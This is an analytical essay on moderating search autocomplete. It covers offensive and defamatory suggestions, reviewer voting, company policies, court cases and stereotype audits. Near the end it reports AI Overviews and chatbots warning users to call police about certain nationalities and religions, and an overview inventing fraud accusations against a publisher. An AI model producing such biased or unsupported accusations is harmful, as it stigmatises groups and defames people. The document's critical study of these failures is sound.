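A true accusation can be a useful suggestion, such as "serial killer" followed by the name of someone convicted of serial murder. A conviction is fairly easy to check, at least if nobody else well known has the same name. Deciding whether to allow the suggestion is harder if the person is awaiting trial or denies an allegation made by a newspaper. A false suggestion could do the person lasting damage, so a company has good reason to wait for a verdict.

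False accusations don't always sound insulting. Barack Obama's opponents falsely called him a Muslim, which is an ordinary description of well over a billion people. The harm came from using the label to suggest that he was hiding something. Reviewers who consider only whether a phrase is offensive will approve a suggestion like this, so they also need to ask whether it is true.

Reviewers should usually be more lenient with questions about historical figures. "Was woodrow wilson [a racist]" is a serious question about an American president who died in 1924, and few people would type it to damage his reputation. Hazen and colleagues suggest that search engines may not need to suppress such queries if they can confirm that the person is long dead and historically important. That can't be the only test, however, because "Hitler was [right]" also concerns a dead historical figure but threatens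 living people.

Offensive remarks in the news are harder to judge. In 2018 Donald Trump used a profanity to describe African countries, and editors had to decide whether to print it. Hazen and colleagues suggest that a search engine could allow an offensive query while the story is in the news and suppress it afterwards. This would help people find the coverage, but it would also show the insult to people who had started typing something else. A search engine can often avoid repeating the insult by offering a neutral suggestion, such as "trump africa remark", that would lead to many of the same articles.

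### When a minority bears the harm

An American reviewer may know "black and tan" only as a drink made with layers of beer, and have no idea that anyone would object to the phrase. In Ireland, it recalls the Black and Tans, a notoriously brutal force that Britain used against the Irish independence movement.

A majority vote will almost never catch a case like this. Suppose 10% of the available judges recognise the phrase as offensive, and nine judges chosen at random vote on it, the number that Yenala and colleagues used. The chance that at least five of the nine will object is:

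P(5 or more of 9) = sum from k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from nine. A majority vote would reject the phrase less than once in 1,000 attempts. If two objections were enough, the chance of rejection would rise to about 23%. But if each judge wrongly objected to 5% of harmless queries, the two-objection rule would also reject about 7% of those queries, compared with almost none under majority rule.

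Choosing the judges more carefully works better than lowering the threshold. If 80% of Irish judges would object, a majority vote of nine Irish judges would catch the phrase about 98% of the time. The company could then suppress it in Ireland and still suggest the drink in the United States, although Irish people living in Boston would continue to see it. Knowing which judges to ask is difficult, however. Hazen and colleagues recommend that a diverse group of people create, maintain and govern the moderation system, since a member with the right background might notice the problem before the vote.

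A minority of reviewers shouldn't always be able to veto a suggestion. Someone who is openly gay may not object to "[person] is [gay]", while someone with strong anti-gay beliefs may find it highly offensive. If any offended minority could veto suggestions, the search engine would have to treat "gay" as an insult. It would make more sense to ask objectors what harm the suggestion does and to whom. A false claim about a private person's sexuality could put that person in danger, which is a much better reason to suppress it than other people's disapproval of gay people.

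Reasons matter more than vote counts, so a rare objection with a good reason should go to a second reviewer even if everyone else approved the suggestion. The written comments that Robertson and colleagues collected show that crowd workers can supply such reasons. The researchers paid about $15 an hour on average and limited each worker to 20 items per batch, which gave workers some time to think and limited any one person's influence.

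Paying people to judge suggestions works only if they give their own answers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) describes experiments, one with 720 people, on crowd workers' use of language models for paid tasks. Discouraging this use reduced it significantly but didn't eliminate it. If several judges ask the same chatbot whether a suggestion is offensive, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

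A company that openly replaced its judges with a language model would have the same problem. The model could read far more suggestions, with their prefixes, than any panel of people. But the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were less accurate for African American English, and nine judgments from one of them wouldn't reflect the different backgrounds that made the Irish panel useful.

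## Company policies, court rulings and the charge of censorship

The large search companies publish at least some of the rules their reviewers apply. Courts have imposed further duties, though they have disagreed about whether a suggestion counts as a statement. Under both the company rules and the court rulings, companies remove suggestions that many people have typed, and critics call this censorship.

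### Google's rules

As of July 2026, Google's general rules for autocomplete exclude dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit and terrorist content, as well as violence, gore and vulgar language. Google also tries to withhold suggestions that would lead to such content or are unlikely to return much reliable material, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event. When its automated systems miss something, staff remove the suggestion and close variations of it.

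Four more rules apply specifically to autocomplete. The examples below are invented.

| Subject | What Google doesn't allow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A position for or against a politician or party, or a claim about voting or the integrity of an election | "vote for orla quint" |
| Health | Potentially hazardous medical claims | "bleach cures measles" |
| Named people | Potentially disparaging or sensitive terms, including ones that expose private information | "orla quint home address" |
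| Serious malevolent acts | Accusations against people or groups without well-established or expert evidence | "orla quint poisoned her rival" |

The election rule covers praise as well as insults, so it should prevent the flattering lists that can result when only negative predictions are removed. But it protects only political subjects. For a film star or a chief executive, Google prohibits disparaging terms but allows compliments. The election rule also seems to apply to true claims. "You can vote by post" is correct in many places, but a strict reviewer would suppress it because it is a claim about taking part in an election.

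Only Google's rule on malevolent acts mentions evidence. "Serial killer" after the name of a convicted murderer would satisfy that rule, but it still disparages a named person. To show it, Google would have to use one of its general exceptions, which cover artistic, educational, historical, documentary and scientific context, and anything that helps people understand and take part in current events. "Was woodrow wilson a racist" easily fits the historical exception. A bribery allegation against a serving mayor is harder to classify, because it could qualify as current events or break the rules on elections and named people. Google says only that it "may" make exceptions, so an outsider can't predict the result.

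No separate rule covers stereotypes. "Girls are bad at math" isn't violent or vulgar and doesn't name anyone, so a reviewer has to decide whether it is hateful or disparaging enough to remove.

The rule on named people goes back at least to June 2016. That month, after a week of questions about autocomplete during the US presidential campaign, Google said it had designed the system to avoid completing a person's name with "offensive or disparaging" terms. Google had made the change some time earlier, after complaints that hurtful suggestions about people appeared too often, and it said the filter followed the same rules "no matter who the person is". The current rule also covers sensitive terms and private information. The current page omits the general promise of equal treatment, although the election rule applies to "any political figure or party".

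### Microsoft's rules

Microsoft publishes much less about suggestions than Google. In *How Bing delivers search results* (2025), it promises to keep suggestions from inadvertently leading users to harmful, offensive or misleading content. It uses automatic and manual methods, some before a suggestion appears and some afterwards. The page doesn't list forbidden categories for suggestions or give special rules for elections, health or named people. Someone who objects to a Bing suggestion has to argue about what "harmful" means, because they can't point to a particular rule as they could with Google.

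Microsoft is more open about search results than about search suggestions. When it removes a result, it tries to put a notice at the bottom of the page, and it publishes reports on removals for copyright, privacy and government requests. It makes no such commitment for suggestions. Users can switch suggestions off to avoid offensive ones, but this doesn't show them what Microsoft has withheld.

### Germany: liability after a complaint

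According to Google, predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", though people might sometimes perceive them that way. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), rejected a similar argument in 2013.

The case began in May 2010, when the founder of a company selling food supplements and cosmetics, called R.S. in the judgment, looked up his own name on Google. The search box suggested his name followed by "Scientology" and by "Betrug" (fraud). R.S. said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that none of the search results linked him to either. He and his company sued.

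Two courts in Cologne ruled for Google. The appeal court reasoned that users would at most take the suggestions to mean that other people had typed these words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages. Since that was true, the court found that R.S. had to tolerate them.

The BGH overturned that decision in *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013). The court asked how an unbiased and sensible user would understand the suggestions. It reasoned that such a user doesn't expect random words, because Google designs the feature to be helpful. The feature favours combinations that many people have searched for, on the theory that a frequent combination usually reflects a real connection. Someone who sees "R.S. fraud" will therefore think that R.S. is, or at least may be, connected with fraud. Even without a precise crime in mind, the user will take "fraud" to mean at least that R.S. took advantage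 of someone in a blameworthy way.

The judges also held that this statement was Google's own, because Google's program had analysed users' searches, formed the word combinations and offered them to other people. Google therefore couldn't rely on the legal protection for companies that merely store or transmit other people's information.

The BGH could blame Google only for failing to take reasonable precautions, because developing the software was a lawful business activity and a defamatory combination could arise only when users searched in a certain way. The court decided that checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. A preventive filter might be necessary for some material, such as child pornography, but no filter could anticipate every violation of someone's personal rights. A search company's duty to check therefore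 normally begins when it learns of a violation. It then has to prevent similar violations, including the return of a suggestion it has already deleted.

The case then returned to the appeal court in Cologne, which ruled in April 2014. The court found for R.S. and his company on the suggestion "Scientology", which Google had at first refused to remove, but awarded no compensation. It rejected their claim about "fraud" because Google had removed that suggestion promptly after the first complaint.

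Some legal scholars thought it inconsistent to call suggestions Google's own content and then apply a duty that German courts had developed for hosts of other people's content. The compromise is still sensible, because a classifier can identify "R.S. fraud" as an accusation but cannot determine whether it is true, and R.S. is the person best placed to point out an error.

Waiting for complaints has two drawbacks, however. Customers may see the accusation for months before the victim does. And once a complaint arrives, the company often can't easily check the facts but loses almost nothing by deleting the suggestion, so it has an incentive to delete it even if the accusation is true.

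### France, Italy and Japan

Five weeks after the German judgment, France's highest civil court reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People who typed "Lyonnaise de g" saw the company name Lyonnaise de garantie followed by "escroc" (crook) as the third suggestion. A Paris appeal court had ordered Google to remove the suggestion and pay one euro in damages. The appeal court reasoned that Google had some control over what appeared because it already filtered pornographic, violent and hateful suggestions and its staff could intervene.

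The Cour de cassation (2013) overturned the order. It reasoned that the suggestion came from a process "purely automatic in its functioning and random in its results", so Google had not intended to call anyone a crook, and the words had no meaning of their own beyond helping people search.

The courts disagreed partly because the two cases relied on different laws. The French company had sued for public insult under a press law of 1881, so Google's intention mattered. R.S. sued to stop an infringement of his rights, which under German law didn't require proof that Google meant to insult him, although Google normally became responsible only once it knew of the infringement. But the judges also disagreed about what the words mean to a reader, and here the German view is more convincing. "Random" is a poor description of a list that Google ranks largely by popularity. Google's lawyers had told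 the Cour de cassation that the algorithm identified the most frequent queries.

French courts can also order a company to remove suggestions without treating them as statements. In a 2012 case brought by SNEP, which represented music producers, the same court considered that Google's suggestions made it easier to infringe their rights. According to IRIS, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal newsletter, the court accepted that removing terms linked with piracy could help prevent infringement, even if only partly effective.

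Other early cases mostly went against Google. As Hiemstra recounts, a French appeals court in 2010 made it remove "arnaque", or scam, from suggestions about a distance-learning college, rejecting the defence that users had typed the word themselves. An Italian businessman won a similar case over "truffatore", or con man. A Japanese court ordered Google to disable suggestions that linked a man to crimes he had nothing to do with and had apparently kept him from finding work. In 2013 the Tokyo District Court ordered Google to pay 300,000 yen, then about $3,100, over similar false links.

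A lawsuit can also spread the rumour it is meant to stop. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, sued Google over 43 search suggestions, some of which linked her name with "escort" and "prostitute". Google deleted them and the two sides settled in January 2015, but by then many people had learned of the suggestions from news reports about the case.

### The United States: Section 230

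American law gives search companies much stronger protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't end when a victim complains, so someone in R.S.'s position in the United States could notify Google and still have no claim.

*O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, which people often cite here, concerned search extracts, the short passages under a link, rather than suggestions. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name in 2012 and found an extract in which "indecency with a child" came just before the title of his unrelated lawsuit. The two cases had appeared on the same page of a digest, and Google's program had cut out the text between them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that Section 230 barred the claim. Neither Google's automated editing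 nor its decision to keep the extract after O'Kroley complained removed its immunity.

The reasoning would probably cover a suggestion that repeats an old query word for word, because a user provided the text. It is less certain to cover a suggestion that a language model composes. If nobody has ever typed "orla quint poisoned her rival", it is hard to name anyone other than the company who provided that information. The model learned from other people's writing, but that does not clearly make those people the source of a new claim.

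An American court may soon have to address a version of this question. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, over false statements its AI generated, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision doesn't make Google liable, and the case isn't about autocomplete.

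### German rulings on AI answers

German courts have considered AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview in question wasn't false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

A Munich case the following year shows how an autocomplete suggestion and an AI answer can add to each other's harm. When people entered the name of a publishing house, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). Anyone who accepted saw an AI overview that began with "Yes" and contained accusations of dubious practices by the publisher. The overview linked the publisher to companies with which it had no connection, and none of the cited pages made that link.

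On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held Google directly responsible for the overview and distinguished the 2013 ruling, reasoning that autocomplete suggests a question while the overview gave an answer. Google could also have checked its summary against the pages it cited without contacting their authors. The publishers had complained on 2 February, but a similar text was still appearing eight days later.

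They had not asked the court to ban the suggestion, so the 2013 rule for autocomplete remains in place. But the Munich reasoning could matter for suggestions that a model writes. LG München I gave particular weight to the fact that the accusation appeared in no source, and the same could be true of a generated suggestion. However, a generated suggestion is still usually a question or a fragment, and the company may have no list of sources to check it against. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google has objected to the decision. German law on AI answers is also unsettled, and the law firm SKW Schwarz has compared the Munich judgment with another decision that took a different approach.

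### The charge of censorship

Suppressing suggestions can do harm even when all of them are unpleasant. Suppose Orla Quint, the invented politician, took a bribe, a local newspaper reported it, and thousands of people searched for "orla quint bribe". Google doesn't suggest the query because it connects a named person with a disparaging term. A voter who types her name to find out when she is speaking sees only suggestions about her age, her husband and her campaign office. Without the filter, the voter would have learned that many people were searching for news of a bribe, and could have followed the suggestion to the newspaper's evidence.

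A rule that treats all politicians alike can still help those with more to hide. If six of the ten most common queries about Quint concern the bribe, and only one of the ten about her honest opponent is hostile, the rule removes six suggestions from her list and one from his.

Filtering errors can bias suggestions further. If a filter catches 95% of insults against one party's candidates and 80% of those against the other's, then for every 100 insults aimed at each side, five get through against the first party and 20 against the second. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, and users couldn't distinguish it from deliberate favouritism. In the Lyonnaise de garantie case, Google's lawyers defended unpleasant suggestions on grounds of free information, arguing that people shouldn't be able to remove help with searching merely because a search might turn up disagreeable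 remarks about them.

Governments may also want to influence suggestions. Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians* reported that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found that Bing did not suggest the names of several Chinese politicians. The missing names don't prove that anyone ordered their removal, but Microsoft's promise to protect users from harm is too general to help outsiders much in judging whether the omissions were legitimate.

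Google and Microsoft both reply that anyone can still type the full query and get results. This makes removing a suggestion importantly different from deleting a web page. Someone who already knows about Quint's bribe has to type a few more letters but can still find the newspaper's article. After Google removed "are jews evil", people asked such questions only about 10% less often, so most of those who wanted to ask did so without the suggestion.

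But the reply works only for people who already know what to ask, and a voter who has never heard of the bribe can't type a query about it. Companies offer suggestions because people use them, and the BGH held Google responsible for what it suggested about R.S. partly because users expect the suggestions to be meaningful. The experiments on what people click are also evidence that suggestions influence people, as is the 10% fall, if the removal caused it. If a suggestion can damage an innocent man by connecting him with fraud, hiding one can protect a guilty politician. A company that justifies its filter by pointing to the power of suggestions can't consistently call them mere shortcuts when someone objects to the filter.

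This doesn't mean companies should stop filtering, since an unfiltered list isn't a fair record of public opinion either. A few hostile people can dominate the suggestions for a rare prefix. R.S. was also in a very different position from Quint, because his case depended on a false claim and he wasn't seeking votes. A reasonable policy would suppress unsupported accusations against anyone but allow a neutral query such as "orla quint bribery investigation" once reliable outlets have reported an investigation. Google's exception for current events is wide enough to permit this. Google could also publish how often it uses that exception for each party, which would make the charge of favouritism easier to test.

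### Who should decide

The search users Jhaver interviewed broadly agreed that search engines should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content, and some would also remove fake news and stereotypes about social groups. In less obvious cases, they saw a conflict between good information and access to different viewpoints, and found it hard to say how a company should resolve it.

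Most participants held the companies responsible for bad suggestions and expected them to make sensible decisions, but they also thought lawmakers, website owners and users should play a part. They expected more moderation from search engines than from social media, though they recognised that moderating suggestions is politically and technically difficult. Their trust in search moderation was declining, which makes it awkward to leave the decisions mainly to the companies. They also wanted to see more of the moderation process.

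A larger survey, which asked about search results rather than suggestions, found less support for removal. In *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023), a representative sample of 398 American adults most favoured informing users about misleading or offensive content, and least favoured removing results completely. More conservative people, and those with less trust in search results, were more likely to oppose moderation. People may well mind losing a suggestion less than losing a result, since removing a suggestion leaves the result available. A warning would also work badly in a suggestion list, because a user who reads "R.S. fraud (unverified)" has still read the accusation.

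Jhaver's participants asked for personal blocking and muting tools, which would let each user decide what is offensive and so avoid much of the dispute about censorship. These tools would not help people in R.S.'s position, because even if he had blocked "fraud" on his own computer, his customers would still have seen it on theirs.

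## What outside audits have found

Search companies publish rules for suggestions but not the lists they have filtered, so outsiders test the rules by typing into the search box and recording the suggestions. A standard audit puts the names of many social groups into the same unfinished question, such as "why are [group] so", and collects the suggestions from several search engines. Choenni and colleagues tested 382 groups with five versions of the question on three search engines, or 5,730 combinations. A program usually does the typing, without an account or search history, so that one person's habits don't affect the suggestions.

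The auditor then has to score the suggestions. People can read and label each one, or a language model can rate each as positive, neutral or negative. Automatic rating is quick, but these ratings don't reliably identify stereotypes. "Why are poor people so [tired]" is negative but may be a sympathetic question, while "why are asians so [good at maths]" is a stereotype that sounds like praise.

An audit that changes only the group's name from one question to the next can reveal unequal treatment that a reviewer would miss by checking one suggestion at a time. The questions have to be short and blunt, because longer, more elaborate ones produced few suggestions when Choenni and colleagues tried them.

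### Why an empty list is ambiguous

Auditors often find that a search engine suggests nothing for some group. The company may be protecting the group, but there are other explanations, as these invented examples show.

| Group | Past searches for "why are [group] so …" | What the search engine does | What the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000, mostly insults | Suppresses the whole list | Nothing |
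| B | 2 | Has too little data to suggest anything | Nothing |
| C | 5,000, mostly harmless | Suppresses the whole list by mistake | Nothing |
| D | 5,000, mostly harmless | Shows the most popular | A list |

For group A, the company might be using an N-strike rule, which stops all suggestions for a prefix once the filters have caught several bad candidates. An auditor who counted every empty list as protection would also credit the company for group B, where it did nothing, and group C, where it made a mistake.

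Trying a neutral prefix, such as "[group] history" or "[group] food", can help narrow this down. If the search engine completes those readily, it has data about the group, so the empty list is more likely to be the result of suppression. That isn't certain, because people may search for a group's food without ever typing "why are [group] so". Comparing search engines also helps. If one lists several insults for a group and another lists nothing, the second company is probably filtering, unless its users search for different things.

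### Early tests and a famous campaign

In one of the first systematic studies, *Why do white people have thin lips?*, Baker and Potts (2013) entered the beginnings of questions about racial, religious, gender and sexual groups into Google and sorted the suggested questions by subject. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people tended to concern their appearance or behaviour, while those about white people tended to concern their sexual attitudes. Questions about black people and gay people were more often negative stereotypes.

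In 2013, UN Women, the United Nations agency for women's rights, released a well-known series of advertisements about search suggestions. Each showed a woman's face with a Google search box over her mouth. The suggestions under "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves", and those under "women shouldn't" included "have rights". According to the text on the advertisements, these were genuine searches from 9 March 2013.

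The campaign was made for publicity, so it is a mistake to cite it as a measurement. The designers picked a few prefixes that gave shocking results on one day and showed none that gave dull ones. The advertisements prove that the suggestions existed, which was enough for a campaign about sexism. They can't show that Google treated women worse than men, because the designers didn't report what it suggested for "men should".

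In December 2016, Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist at the British newspaper The Observer, reported that typing "are jews" into Google brought up the suggestion "are jews evil", and that "are women" also led to "evil". Google removed both suggestions after the newspaper contacted the company, but for a while it still suggested "are muslims bad". Anyone who tried the same question with a list of religions would have found that suggestion in minutes.

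### Which people and groups are protected

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated systems, tested search suggestions about seven people and five groups. Kayser-Bril describes how it took 33 prefixes in three languages, such as "the French are" and "Angela Merkel ist", and entered them repeatedly in the four search engines with more than 1% of the European market, for a total of 1,117 queries. It sent the queries through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, so that location and personal history would not influence the suggestions.

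The search engines returned 5,365 suggestions, 1,789 of them distinct. AlgorithmWatch labelled some as slanderous or demeaning, such as claims that a person is ugly, and some as false, such as claims that a living person is dead. It counted almost one slanderous suggestion per query and one false statement for every two queries. About a fifth of all suggestions were slanderous or demeaning if "per query" includes queries that got no suggestions, and about a seventh if it doesn't. Both figures are high, but the seven people and five groups were not a random sample of what Europeans search for.

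Yahoo's suggestions were the worst by a wide margin. Bing had relatively few bad suggestions per query, but it was often so slow that none appeared in the browser. Among the 762 queries that did get suggestions, Bing gave more slanderous ones than Google. This second count is a better measure of how well the filter works. The count over all queries is a better guide to what users see, provided that Bing is equally slow for them. AlgorithmWatch ran its test over Tor, which slows down connections, so ordinary users may well have seen more of Bing's suggestions.

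Kayser-Bril thought that Google was the only search engine blocking suggestions for some groups that face discrimination. Bing apparently blocked some too, since Hazen and colleagues reported in the same year that it offered no suggestions for "jews are". After reviewing AlgorithmWatch's data, Microsoft said it had acted on the suggestions that broke its policies. This helps the people named, but the same queries are less useful for a later test because Microsoft may have fixed only those. An auditor who wants to measure improvement should keep some queries secret.

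Choenni and colleagues collected stereotypes from search suggestions to test language models. They chose search engines because people privately ask them things they might not admit in a survey. They discarded neutral suggestions, so their data can show which groups attracted the most stereotypes but not what share of suggestions were stereotypes. They collected 171 stereotypes for 11 age groups (about 16 per group), 36 for ten religious groups (fewer than four per group), and none for 12 groups defined by sexuality. Google had switched off suggestions for several often-targeted groups, including black and Jewish people, and most of the offensive stereotypes came from Yahoo.

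In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2023) tested the query "why are [group] so" on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. The search engines most heavily moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, politics and ethnic or regional communities. They moderated suggestions about age and gender much less, and these included derogatory stereotypes. Google and DuckDuckGo filtered heavily, while Yahoo was more permissive.

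Companies may consider jokes about millennials less dangerous than insults about a religious minority, with some reason. The weak protection for gender is harder to defend, because sexist suggestions have embarrassed Google since at least the UN Women campaign. The differences may also be unplanned, because companies may have built up their filters in response to complaints. If religious and gay rights organisations complain more often than older people do, those filters will protect some groups much better than others.

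### Google and Baidu

Most audits have used English and Western search engines. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, repeated the test on Google in English and on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, in Chinese. They used 146 of the groups from Leidinger and Rogers, leaving out those with no direct Chinese equivalent, such as "frat boys". They collected the suggestions in November 2023 with a program that simulated an anonymous user.

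Chinese has a formal and a conversational way of asking "why are they so", and researchers auditing Baidu's search suggestions used both. Each version produced nearly 1,200 suggestions, but only 579 appeared in both lists. A small change in wording changed about half the results, which is a good reason to distrust any audit that relies on a single phrase.

| | Google, in English | Baidu, in Chinese |
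|---|---|---|
| Groups defined by sexual orientation that got suggestions | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Nationalities that got suggestions | About half of 47 | All 47 |
| Ethnic and regional groups that got suggestions | 9 of 30 | Nearly all of 30 |
| Suggestions that changed the question or the group | 53% | 41% |

The empty lists seem to have had different causes on the two search engines. Baidu returned no suggestions for boomers, hipsters or blondes, whom Chinese users probably don't ask about much. Google returned none for homeless people, Black Americans or Asian kids, although English speakers certainly discuss all three. Liu and colleagues conclude that Baidu mostly lacked data and Google mostly suppressed suggestions. This is probably right, but they inferred it from the names of the groups because they had no access to either company's logs.

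Another complication, shown in the last row of the table, is that some suggestions change the user's question. A search engine may respond to "why are schoolgirls so" with "why are teenagers so depressed", which is about a different group, or with a question about the number of female students at American universities. All of Baidu's suggestions about sexual orientation changed the question. One was "why can't we talk about bisexuality?" These changes could come from a filter that steers users away from stereotypes, or the system could have offered the nearest match because few people had typed the original question.

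Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4 rate the suggestions that kept both the question and the group. More than half were negative in every category they could compare, except for nationalities on Google. Suggestions about age and gender had the highest rates of negativity, and Baidu's suggestions were more negative than Google's in most categories. Google's suggestions for "females" included "emotional", "materialistic" and "immature", and Baidu's for old people included "stubborn", "selfish" and "stupid".

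These percentages leave out every group for which Google showed no suggestions, so they can be high even if its filter removed many negative ones. Suppose an unfiltered search engine shows ten suggestions for each of 100 groups, and six of each ten are negative. If a filter removes all suggestions for 60 of the groups, the number of negative suggestions falls from 600 to 240, but their share of the remaining suggestions is still 60%. An audit should therefore report both the share of negative suggestions and the number of groups with no suggestions.

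Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate the suggestions, but acknowledge that it may not judge Chinese text accurately. It rated "busy" as a negative suggestion about poor people. The phrase "why are they so" also lends itself to complaints, so the results don't show that more than half of all suggestions about these groups are negative.

The studies by Choenni, Leidinger and Liu and their colleagues all found the most problematic suggestions in the categories of age and gender. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because all three used the same basic question and similar lists of groups. Still, together they cover two languages and at least four search engines, and all three found that Google protected groups defined by sexual orientation.

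### From suggestions to generated answers

The figures for Google and Baidu are now three years old, and much of the outside testing since then has covered other features. In 2025 Global Witness tested TikTok's suggestions with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. In January 2026 researchers at the Australian ADM+S Centre spent a week collecting the first page of Google results for queries about conspiracy theories such as chemtrails. They compared Google's AI Overviews with the pages those overviews linked to and with the ordinary results. They also searched for the same subjects in neutral words for comparison.

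Tests of language models themselves have grown much larger. StereoTales, a study by the French company Giskard, tested 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in every model, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026).

People without research training can use the same method, since it only takes two searches that differ by a word. In July 2026, many people noticed that Google's AI Overviews answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a black doctor. Katie Miller, an American political adviser, called the response "peak woke". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google attributed the response to the web pages its system had picked up for that search, and said its Gemini chatbot did not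 give the same answer. Another pair of searches caused a much bigger scandal three weeks later.

### Being "alone with" someone

In August 2026 a Reddit user found that Google's AI Overviews gave very different responses to people who typed that they were alone with someone, depending on who the other person was. The Overviews were generated answers to complete queries and did not involve autocomplete.

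Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed the finding on 20 August for the website Futurism. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the overview advised anyone in immediate danger or feeling unsafe to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call 911. It then said there was cause for worry only if the user felt "threatened or uncomfortable", and gave more safety advice. "I'm alone with an Indian" produced a similar warning. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that for a Briton the overview suggested making a cup of tea.

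That Thursday night Bhaskar Mitra, who co-wrote the 2014 study of how people use Bing's suggestions, searched Google for "am alone with a muslim" after seeing a post about it on Instagram. He too got a harmful answer, but not when he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu". He noted in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) that other people had reported harmful answers about other religions and identities.

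The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout made the story famous in France on 23 August with a video of two searches. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, quotes both answers. For "je suis seule avec un italien" (I am alone with an Italian), Google advised her to enjoy the Italian charm but to listen to her intuition if she didn't feel safe. For an Algerian, the second sentence of the answer already gave the numbers for reaching the police by phone or text. "Seule" is feminine, so the French query also indicates that the user is a woman, which the English one doesn't. This may have made a warning more likely, but it can't explain why the answers for the two men differed.

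The pattern had exceptions. Hajdari reports that the overview for a Haitian read that nationality "doesn't change the fact that you are simply with another person". Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) describes a test by the German broadcaster DW in which the answers about Indian, Colombian and South African men included safety concerns, but those about German and British men did not.

### How much a pair of screenshots can prove

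Mitra suggested that people might be getting different answers because Google varies them by place, time or user, or because it samples from the model's possible answers instead of always using the most likely one. If answers are partly random, two searches are very weak evidence of bias. Suppose every nationality has the same 30% chance of drawing a warning. Someone who tries two nationalities once each has a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) of getting a warning for only one of them, which could look like bias.

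People also share the shocking pairs and forget the rest, so the number of posts online doesn't show whether the warnings depend on nationality. Repeating the searches would settle that. If every search had a 30% chance of producing a warning, regardless of nationality, ten searches for each of two nationalities would produce at least eight warnings for one and at most two for the other only about once in 800 attempts.

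None of the published reports describes repetition on that scale. But chance would have produced about as many warnings about Britons as about Indians, and the reports from Futurism, DW and the French press all show a difference in the same direction. A real difference between nationalities is by far the most likely explanation, though nobody outside Google can say how large it was.

### Google's explanation and correction

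Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also said that results could vary a lot between searches and that the "inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group", as quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*. Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026).

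There is some support for this. After Futurism contacted Google, searches about nationalities began to return neutral answers, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still returned the warning. The answer about the Italian also briefly mentioned feeling unsafe. A system that treats "alone" as a possible sign of danger could produce both results.

But the searches about Britons also included "alone", and they produced answers about tea. The flag can explain why warnings appeared, but not why they appeared only for some nationalities, unless the group's name also affected the flag or the answer. One possibility is that a classifier scores the whole sentence for danger. In an invented example, "I'm alone with a Briton" scores 0.45 and "I'm alone with a Somali" scores 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, a small bias in the score is enough to change the answer from one about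 tea to one about calling the police.

Saliou also tried similar statements on three chatbots, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for the French technology site Next. To varying degrees, all three were more favourable to the Western nationalities tested than to several African ones, and all three treated Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when asked directly, so the test was not quite the same for each chatbot. A faulty flag at Google could not have caused the ChatGPT and Claude results. Those models probably learned the association from similar text.

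The correction is also hard to judge. Hajdari, citing HuffPost, reports that by 26 August the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context. If the English answers had already become neutral when Futurism contacted Google, the French video of 23 August suggests that the first correction had not reached the French answers, or had not reached every user. The Virginia Beach result suggests that the correction dealt with the names of nationalities but did not fix the underlying cause.

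Some answers may have improved simply because news coverage gave Google new pages to draw on. Islam Channel reports that a later overview called being alone with a Muslim "completely normal, safe" and mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews, so it must have drawn on information about the scandal. Few web pages can have contained the words "I'm alone with a Muslim" before August, so the query was something like a data void. Within days, many news articles contained those words and criticised the warning. An overview based on those articles would improve even if Google changed nothing. A similar query that no journalist has written about would be a better test.

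### Carrying filters from one feature to another

By 2023 Google's autocomplete was so cautious that it suggested nothing after "why are [group] so" for about half the nationalities that Liu and colleagues tested. Three years later, Google's AI Overviews, which appear on the same page, included advice to call the police about foreigners. This contrast alone doesn't show that Google should have used its autocomplete filters on AI Overviews as well.

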